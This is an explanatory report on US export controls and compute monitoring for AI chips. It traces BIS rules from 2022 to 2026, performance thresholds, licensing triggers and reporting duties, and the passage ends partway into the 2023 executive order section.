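# United States chip export controls and compute monitoring: what is reported now and how the duties could grow

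## How US chip export controls work

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules on who outside the country may receive the processors that train and run the most capable AI models, and on what terms. The current version took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the government takes comments until 19 January 2027. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a range of other countries, five of them new to the list, and to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of compute (computing power) to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

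### The statute, the agency and the rulebook

The legal authority for the controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The Act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of sensitive items, require licences for moving them and prohibit unauthorised shipments. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act also lets BIS issue binding rules without the usual step of publishing a proposal and taking comments first. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the terms for chip sales to China, took effect the day it was published, with no prior comment period.

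The two most important entries on the control list are 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence for a given sale. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions.

The EAR mostly regulate movements, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another. A transfer within a country is a change of end user or end use while the item stays in the same foreign country. For example, if a distributor in Texas ships a server to Dubai, that is an export. If the Dubai buyer then sells it to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is a re-export, and if that firm passes it to another Malaysian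 company, that is a transfer. Each can need its own licence. Transit stops don't change the destination, so a server that only changes planes in Dubai on its way to Shanghai counts as an export to China.

Renting out time on a chip does not involve shipping it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could therefore use one remotely in a third country. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap without changing the definition of an export. It applies the licence requirement to the delivery of the chips, or to a later change in what they do.

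### Why AI chips, and how BIS measures them

BIS singled out AI chips because of what armed forces could do with the models that run on them. The concern behind BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is military decision-making, planning and logistics. Guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 refers to nuclear weapons, hypersonic and other advanced missiles, and the analysis of battlefield effects. By November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the list had grown to include cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. (That document refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official wording. The chips are the same.)

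All of this concerns potential use. The same processor can train a shopping recommender or a model that helps design a missile, and nothing about the hardware reveals which. So BIS draws its line by power. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which a technical note to entry 3A090 defines:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of the computation in AI models consists of such steps. The 2 in the formula is needed because manufacturers' data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, one can therefore multiply the peak rate on the data sheet by the number of bits.

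Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, about 989.5 trillion per second, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. Multiplying by bit length makes the two figures comparable, and if a chip's score varies with precision, the highest one counts. BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, set the main threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

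TPP can also be added up across chips, so BIS can set limits for whole facilities. The data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule is a total TPP of 12 million, which equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch.

### Reaching chips made abroad

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Singapore never enters the United States. BIS still claims jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad can fall under the EAR because it was made with US technology.

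The foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers an item only if it belongs to 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry and meets one of two production tests. Either the item is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it is made in a plant that is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. The plant test is broader because a single "major component" is enough to meet it, and that term includes any equipment essential to production, even testing machines. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools at some stage, so in practice very little falls outside the rule.

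A foreign product that merely contains controlled American parts generally stays outside the EAR if those parts make up 25 per cent or less of its value (10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations). The direct product rule has no such exception. It applies to AI chips bound for any country, and the November 2026 rule did not change this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a chip covered by the direct product rule remains under the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

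### What triggers a licence

Whether a transaction under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who it is for and what it will be used for there. Any one of these can be enough to require a licence.

The oldest and simplest test is a chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Macau gets the same treatment. Licence requirements also cover two other groups, D:1 and D:4, which BIS maintains for national security and missile-technology reasons. In November, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to buyers who could not have bought them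 openly.

Supplying controlled chips to a restricted-country company requires a licence wherever the company operates. A company counts as one if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Chips for a Chinese group's data centre in Frankfurt, for example, need a licence even though Germany is not on any of these lists. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace beneficial ownership across their whole customer base.

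The intended use of an item can make a licence necessary even when its destination and recipient do not. For example, foreign-made items meant for building or maintaining a supercomputer in China have long been able to come under the EAR because of that use. The November rule added foreign data centres that give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. For these data centres, the duty can arise after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Norway buys its chips lawfully and takes on a large Chinese client two years later, its owner or operator must get BIS's authorisation for the change. BIS can also notify a particular company that a licence requirement applies to it.

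BIS can approve exports that require a licence. It reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they are expected to be refused, and others case by case, weighing the facts of each sale with other agencies. The January 2026 revision moved chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, when they are exported from the United States to buyers in China. It kept the presumption of denial for restricted-country companies elsewhere.

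### Knowledge and red flags

Several of these duties, including the data-centre control, apply only if a company has "knowledge" of the forbidden destination, user or use. Under the definition BIS applies, this includes both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

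NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, traces the knowledge standard in the EAR to 1996 and notes that the US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same one since 1988. In that law, the standard covers companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes. Chip sellers likewise cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. A distributor who suspects that a Malaysian buyer is a front and decides not to look into it can have knowledge in the legal sense without having confirmed the suspicion.

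BIS presents its know-your-customer (KYC) guidance as advice on acting under the knowledge standard, not as a change to it. The seller first checks the transaction for red flags, which are warning signs about the customer, the product or the delivery. If there are none, the seller can generally rely on what the customer has said. If there are any, the seller has to inquire. If the inquiry does not resolve the doubt, the seller should either drop the deal or give BIS the facts and apply for a licence. The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", or discouraging customers from volunteering awkward information.

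The May 2025 guidance gives examples of red flags for AI chips. Crowell & Moring highlights two of them, a buyer who gives no final delivery or installation address and a data centre that cannot affirm it has the infrastructure to run the equipment. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted-country entities, and a refusal or inability to answer is itself a red flag, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

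Under this arrangement, private companies do most of the investigating. Exporters collect ownership charts, site details and customer lists because they cannot safely ship without them, and the government receives much of that material only if it asks.

### How information reaches the government

| Channel | When the information moves | Does BIS have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export filing | With shipments leaving the United States | No |
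| Licence application, with its certifications | Before a licensed sale | No |
| Advance notification | Before using certain exceptions or exclusions | No |
| Periodic report | Monthly, quarterly or half-yearly | No |
| Company records | At any time while the duty to keep them lasts | Yes |
| Inspection abroad | Before a licence or after delivery | Yes |

Electronic export filings provide the least information of these. Exporters submit them through the government's Automated Export System and enter the code NLR to certify that a shipment needs no licence. The system records exports from the United States, so it would not show a later sale from Dubai to Kuala Lumpur.

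Under BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, licence applicants file online and must give the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. A licence obtained without that disclosure is void. BIS does not release the contents of applications to the public unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security approves.

Some applications must include certifications. An exporter who wants case-by-case review for an H200-class sale to China must certify, with supporting data, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. The exporter must also list remote users that are located in any of eight named countries or have an ultimate parent there. Other certificates are not sent to BIS. For instance, a chip supplier may give its customer a signed statement that an item could fall under the foreign direct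 product rule, and the customer keeps the statement in its files.

Advance notification is a lighter requirement than a licence. The October 2023 rule created a licence exception for certain less powerful chips, under which the exporter notified BIS of a planned sale and BIS had 25 days to allow it or require a licence. Under a related provision in the November 2026 rule, a data centre whose restricted-country customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system does not need a licence if someone files with BIS to claim the exclusion.

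Periodic reports vary in how much they reveal. Exporters of certain sensitive items report twice a year for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. These older reports give the control-list entry, the number of units and the country of destination, but not the customer's name. Since 2025 chip factories have had to report much more for some of their clients. According to BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, a factory that makes 3A090.a chips (the data-centre class) for an "authorized" designer must report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Authorized status lets a design company use outside factories under conditions. The factory's report gives the designer's name, address and contact, the products and quantities sold, and a completed KYC form on the end user. The monthly reports that the November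 rule introduced for some sales to the five newly listed countries also name the parties and their ultimate parents.

Companies keep all other information themselves until an official requests it. BIS's *Period of retention* requires them to keep records for five years from the latest of the export, any re-export, transfer or diversion the company knows of, or the end of the transaction. A seller who ships in 2026 and learns of a resale that took place in 2029 must therefore keep its records until 2034. BIS now also expects exporters to obtain and keep evidence of the foreign data centre's own checks on its customers. BIS therefore has to ask for most of the best information about who is renting the chips abroad.

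Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records*, officials may ask people in the United States to open their records, and they encourage voluntary cooperation. If that fails, BIS explains, they can issue a subpoena and ask a federal district court to enforce it. People outside the country who must keep records under the EAR also have to produce them on request, at no charge. This duty is harder to enforce against an unwilling firm in another jurisdiction, and the more practical threat is probably losing future chip supplies.

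The 2018 Act also authorises BIS to make on-site checks. Officials can examine a proposed recipient before deciding on a licence application (a pre-licence check) and check on the goods after delivery (a post-shipment verification). BIS undertakes to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, so in practice these checks depend heavily on that government's cooperation. Each visit covers one site on one day, and a server can be moved the following week. One proposal for closing that gap is location verification, in which the chip itself would help confirm its approximate location.

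## 2022 to January 2025: from a limit on chips to a worldwide licensing system

BIS wrote most of the AI chip controls in four rules between October 2022 and January 2025. Usually, companies found a way around the existing limit, BIS widened it, and the wider limit took more information to enforce. By the end of the period, on paper, an exporter needed a licence or an exception to send a leading AI chip to any country, and the largest foreign data-centre operators had to report regularly to BIS how many chips they held.

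### October 2022: limits on speed and connections

The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090 and required exporters to get a licence to send the chips it covered to China. BIS soon extended the requirement to Macau. The entry covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle.

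Until 2022 most Chinese companies could buy the same data-centre chips as anyone else. The 2022 rule ended that and came with several related controls. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022) groups them as new control-list entries, wider foreign direct product rules, controls on particular users and uses, and restrictions on what US persons may do. The foreign direct product rules probably accounted for most of the chip limits' effect. BIS later wrote that the controls also reduced China's ability to make such chips itself.

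The paperwork was light by later standards. Exporters submitted licence applications and the usual electronic export filings, and BIS published model text for the certificates that suppliers give their customers about the foreign direct product rule.

Nvidia's A100, the leading data-centre chip when BIS drafted the rule, only just met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but connects at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a Chinese version of the H100 that connects at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Both chips complied with the rule without giving up computing speed, because lowering either figure was enough to take a chip outside the entry.

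BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Some complained about the rule's complexity. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate sales to be safe. Another said it affected tens of millions of components, goods, software and technologies, each needing some analysis or marking. BIS disagreed that only specialists could follow the rule, but simplified the calculations anyway.

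Commenters also objected that BIS had not consulted industry properly before publishing. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that a longer delay would have defeated the rule's purpose because Chinese buyers with six months' notice could have stockpiled chip-making equipment and parts for supercomputers. This is a good argument for acting quickly when buyers can store the goods, but a weaker explanation for why BIS seemed to one commenter unready to advise the public on the rule soon after publishing it.

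The longest-lasting objection was about foreign competition. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS agreed that controls imposed by one country alone can put that country's companies at a disadvantage, but said it was keeping the controls as narrow as national security allowed.

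### October 2023: total power, density and the parent company

The October 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800 by dropping the connection-speed condition. BIS explained in general terms that it had learned that additional chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. From then on, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled regardless of its connection speed.

A limit on total power alone would have invited another workaround, because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. BIS therefore added performance density:

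Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies (those that compute) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processors use. It excludes memory dies stacked beside the processor. If a manufacturer stacks logic dies on top of each other, the area of every layer counts.

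The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If a designer cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density. Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the top class, 3A090.a, if its density is at least 5.92, so all four chips would need the same licence as the original. BIS put chips with somewhat lower scores in a second class, 3A090.b.

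The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also appear on BIS's lists of close partners. BIS gave the risk of diversion to China as the reason. For most of the added countries outside D:5, it promised to review applications with a presumption of approval. Where BIS expects to grant a licence, the requirement works largely as a reporting duty, since the exporter identifies the buyer and the goods in advance, but BIS can still stop an unusual export.

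Controls based on destination did not catch Chinese companies that bought through foreign subsidiaries, so the rule added a headquarters test for companies from restricted countries. Exporters had been able to establish the destination from a delivery address, but now they also needed to know who owned the customer and any parent companies.

Some of the new information requirements concerned labelling. Certain chips and computers are on the control list for other reasons, such as their encryption features. BIS added a ".z" paragraph to nine of these entries for products that also exceed the AI limits. Exporters had to write ".z" at the start of the product description in their electronic filings, even for shipments below the usual $2,500 reporting threshold, which let officials identify AI hardware in the data. Sellers also had to print the 3A090, 4A090 or .z classification on the commercial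 invoice. Companies abroad had asked for this because a foreign manufacturer cannot easily follow rules on US-controlled chips without knowing which of its parts are controlled.

### The Notified Advanced Computing exception

The density and TPP limits also covered products that few people would use to train a large model in a data centre, including some powerful gaming cards. BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for these products and for the less powerful 3A090.b chips, but not for data-centre chips in the 3A090.a class.

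For Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based there, an exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a notification contained:

- the exporter's name
- a contact person
- the product and its model number
- its TPP
- its performance density
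- a data sheet or other evidence of how the maker designed and marketed it, in particular whether for data centres or consumers
- the parties to the sale, including the purchaser, the consignees and the end user
- the quantity and value
- the expected use

Each notification could name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor could not be a party. An exporter therefore could not clear a bulk shipment to a wholesaler and leave the final buyers unnamed. Two exporters selling the same card to the same customer had to file separately. If BIS raised no objection, its tracking system issued a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day, and the exporter entered that number in the electronic export filing so that BIS could match the notice with the shipment.

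When one company asked whether the waiting period existed only to check the technical figures, BIS replied that it would also consider the quantity, the customer and the use, and that it would therefore not publish a list of eligible chips. This left exporters less certain about which products they could sell, because under NAC the same card could be acceptable for one buyer and not for another. But exporters avoided a full licence application, and BIS saw a named end user for each sale. Shipments to D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5 could use the exception without any notice.

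### January 2025: chip factories and packaging firms

The October 2023 limits depended on somebody knowing a chip's TPP, and very often only the designer did. Most AI chip designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms. The foundry or a separate packaging company then assembles the finished product. A dishonest designer could understate a chip's performance, collect the chips from Taiwan and pass them to a Chinese company.

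BIS had given foundries a red flag for spotting controlled chips. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked close to the processor), the foundry had to treat it as probably controlled, whatever the customer claimed. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this rule was too weak, for three reasons. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging firm combine them into a more powerful chip. And some contracts prevented foundries from examining the design files, which are hard to interpret in any case. BIS also described evasion through intermediaries and shell companies as persistent.

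The January 2025 foundry rule therefore reversed the default by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip was a 3A090.a data-centre chip, and so needed a licence for every destination, unless they could show otherwise. "Advanced" meant made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. This includes many ordinary products, such as phone processors.

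A foundry could rebut the presumption through the identity of the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Sony and Tesla, whose statements about their chips a foundry could accept. Other designers could count as "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of partner countries, had no presence or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agreed to let the foundry report on them. As first issued, the rule gave them this status automatically only until 13 April 2026. After that a designer had to apply for approval and would keep authorised status for 180 days from its application. (BIS changed the foundry provisions again in 2026.)

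For other designers, either the foundry or an approved packaging company had to attest to the finished chip's transistor count. If the foundry packaged the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it could attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. If another company packaged it, that company had to be one of 24 that BIS had approved, such as Amkor, ASE or Samsung. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

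No one counts transistors individually for this purpose. The rule uses an approximation:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the manufacturing process × die area

For example, if a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 30 billion, however many transistors the designer actually put on it. The foundry then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package. BIS chose this measure because a foundry knows its own process and can learn the final die count from the packaging firm, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer for either figure.

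#### What the foundries reported

Section 743.9 of the regulations required quarterly reports on authorised designers, including on chips that were only presumed to be 3A090.a. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered sales from January to the end of April, though the preamble starts the period on 31 January and the binding text on 15 January. Foundries did not have to report on the 33 approved designers, so the reports concerned the companies BIS knew least about. BIS reserved the right to extend the reporting to approved companies if they became a concern.

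The vetting form in each report had 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Many are the sort of thing a careful bank clerk would check:

- Does the company lack a website, or use an email address without its own domain name?
- Does its phone number have a different country code from its address?
- Do public records contradict its claims, for instance by showing only a handful of employees at a supposedly large enterprise?
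- Do its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the US government's screening lists?
- Is the final destination a freight forwarder?
- Is the customer paying more than the market price?

If the answer to any question was yes, the foundry had to record how it had resolved the matter, and an unresolved yes counted as a red flag. Much of this was already standard advice, but the foundry now sent its answers to BIS instead of keeping them in its files.

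Designers and packaging firms that applied to join the approved lists disclosed more. They had to describe their ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, list every physical address, explain any relationship with government or military organisations, name the advanced chips they expected to work on and those chips' known uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

BIS estimated that the changes to licence exceptions, including these reports and requests, would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work a year, or about 14 minutes per submission. That seems too short to check a designer's corporate hierarchy, its managers' other posts and its payment arrangements, so the estimate probably covers filling in and sending the forms but little of the investigation behind them. BIS also expected 375 more licence applications a year.

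#### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, accepted the rule's aim but objected to its reach. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered far too small for training AI. It partly conceded BIS's worry about combining small dies, suggesting that if BIS was concerned about chips of that size packaged with high-bandwidth memory, the exemption could be limited to chips without such memory or an equivalent capability, such as direct die-to-die connections.

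The association's request about prototypes seems stronger. Foundries let several customers share one wafer to test their designs, typically making a few hundred dies of each. A few hundred small dies are of little use for training a model, yet the foundry had to follow the same procedure for each submission. If BIS wanted to keep some control, the association proposed a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run. It also asked BIS to exempt test chips that a foundry makes only to check its own processes.

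The attestations also posed a practical problem. The rule required an outside packaging firm's statement about the final product before the foundry could ship wafers to that firm, when the finished chip did not yet exist. The association wrote that the firm could then describe only the planned package, and only with technical details from the foundry. The plan may itself come from the customer, which weakens the claim that counting transistors removes the need to rely on the customer's word. The association also wanted BIS to exclude from the transistor count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and serve to make manufacturing more even.

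### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and computers containing them, to every country. Most of its duties never applied in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It remains the most extensive compute monitoring system the US government has published as a regulation.

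Earlier rules had dealt with one sale at a time. BIS was now worried about large clusters of chips in third countries, which Chinese companies might reach through smuggling or by renting access, and about the models that someone could train there. The preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical and biological weapons, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. It also acknowledges that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if trustworthy companies held them in secure conditions. The rule therefore tried to sort buyers worldwide by how trustworthy and secure they were.

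#### Tiers and quantities

Law firms described the result as three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the bottom tier as Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, including close US partners such as Poland, Israel and Singapore.

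Each middle-tier country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval for licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments that signed agreements aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States could double their allocation. The White House presented the cap as a guarantee of supply for foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses. BIS promised a public dashboard showing the amount licensed to each country since 13 January 2025.

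Much of the new paperwork followed from the need to keep a running total for each quota. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, sets out several ways a buyer could receive chips, each with its own information duties.

| Route | Limit | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Company from an allied country, operating in one | No fixed quantity | A one-time customer certificate if its chips reached 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s) |
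| Small purchases | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year (about 1,700 H100s) | A customer certificate for each qualifying export, with extra notices for large shipments and used-up limits |
| Ordinary licence in the middle tier | 790 million TPP per country to the end of 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | An application with a purchase order and total TPP |
| National validated end user | Per company and country, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | Half-yearly chip inventories and customer lists |
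| Universal validated end user | A quarter of the company's AI computing power outside the allied countries, 7 per cent in any one country there | Half-yearly chip inventories and advance notice of new sites and transfers |

The exemption for small purchases had a limit, which applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips. It covered purchases from all suppliers, so no single supplier could know whether a customer had reached it. The customer therefore certified that it had not, and the exporter emailed the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The exporter also had to warn BIS before any shipment totalling 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A customer that used up its allowance had to report this itself. BIS could have compared the certificates, but a buyer who set up several apparently unrelated companies might still have obtained an allowance for each. Exempt purchases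 did not count towards the country's allocation, which BIS calculated from licensed chips only.

The rule's control on models, described below, started at 10²⁶ training operations. At its peak rate of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, one H100 would need about 1.17 million days to perform that many. With 1,700 H100s the job would take almost two years, and with 50,000 a little over three weeks. Both would take longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak rate throughout. The 1,700-chip exemption was therefore small enough to keep its users from training the largest models for a good while. A country's full allocation of 50,000 chips could train one much sooner if one company gathered it in one place, so BIS needed other tools for that case.

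#### Validated data centres

Companies that wanted to build at a larger scale could apply to become validated end users. A company from an allied country could seek universal status and build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Other companies, except those from Macau and D:5, could seek national status for one country at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to validated companies did not count against the host country's allocation.

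In return, BIS would have received a report every six months from each validated company, listing the types and quantities of chips it had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or resold at each facility. National validated users also had to submit a list of current customers and include potential customers in their applications. Universal users had to give 180 days' notice of exports to a data centre in a new location and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. All validated companies had to open their records and sites to US review.

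National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the authorised country. The rule gave the example of measuring "ping times" to nearby secure servers. A ping time is how long a message takes to reach another computer and return, and a short one shows that the two cannot be far apart. This was a simple form of location verification, although BIS asked applicants only to describe their ability to do it.

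The security conditions required data centres to meet the federal government's standard for cloud systems that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to check this every year. Server areas could have no windows, and data centres needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to log how customers used their systems, vet staff for past work with Chinese government bodies or military organisations, and remove their dependence on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from Chinese producers. They also had to report investors from Macau or a D:5 country, except those with small stakes. If a chip shipment was lost, stolen or tampered with in transit, they had 30 days to report it to BIS.

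In January 2025 BIS also expanded the reporting requirements of the Notified Advanced Computing exception. In addition to the information required in 2023, exporters would have had to give the chip's memory bandwidth, all notifications and licences that BIS had approved for the customer in the past 12 months, and whether the chips would go into a cluster. If so, they would also have had to give the cluster's total TPP and say whether outside parties would use it, for example through cloud services.

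#### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, so controlling chips does little if someone can email the finished model abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for weights and required a licence to export them anywhere, with an exception for companies from allied countries that met certain storage conditions. BIS would review licence applications from other companies with a presumption of denial.

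Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the control applied only to the most advanced closed-weight models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold started at 10²⁶ training operations and could rise. If a developer published the weights of a model as capable as some closed ones, the control would no longer cover models trained with less computation than it takes to reach that level of capability, because BIS had little reason to restrict a capability that anyone could download. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a particular model fell below the threshold.

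The weights control extended the rules from who held the chips to the models trained on them. BIS applied a foreign direct product rule, so a model trained abroad on controlled chips could come under US jurisdiction even if no American company had taken part. Validated data centres needed permission to train a covered model in the middle tier or for a customer from outside the allied countries. BIS also added a red flag for cloud providers, under which a provider that helped such a customer train a covered model was to ask whether the customer intended to export it, and if necessary apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. These restrictions did not apply to ordinary use of finished models over the internet unless the United States adopted equivalent ones for computing at home.

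#### Security reasons and commercial objections

BIS argued that the three-year quantities would give industry predictability and slow the unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. It declined to set figures for later years because the technology and the security needs were changing. As with the earlier rules, BIS published the rule before taking comments, but this time it gave companies until 15 May 2025 before most duties applied. They had a further eight months to meet the main security standards. The official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 comments by mid-May.

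Two months after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that several years of US controls had led many customers to shift to non-US suppliers. It added that other governments were negotiating trade deals for their own companies while the United States had concluded none. It asked the Commerce Department to study whether the controls had met their security aims and how far foreign firms had replaced American technology. About 70 per cent of the industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, so the companies are exposed to such a shift, but the figure does not measure how large the shift has been.

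The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. In early 2025 a data-centre builder in the middle tier had few good alternatives to American AI chips, so BIS could attach demanding conditions and expect most buyers to accept them. The association worried about what those buyers would do once they had a choice. A customer that must disclose its clients and admit US inspectors has a reason to look for another supplier, even if BIS approves every purchase.

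## 2023 to January 2025: proposals to report cloud customers and large computing clusters

Export controls cover chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. An American company that builds a cluster in Iowa exports nothing, and BIS had held since 2009 that renting the cluster to a customer in Shanghai also fell outside the EAR. The Biden administration relied on two other laws to learn about computing inside the country. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on preparing industry for national defence, to cover AI developers and owners of large clusters. It used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, to cover cloud providers with foreign customers. BIS published a detailed proposal under each law in 2024, but neither became a final rule.

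### Executive order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.2, companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, the ownership and protection of their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or do harm. Separately, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

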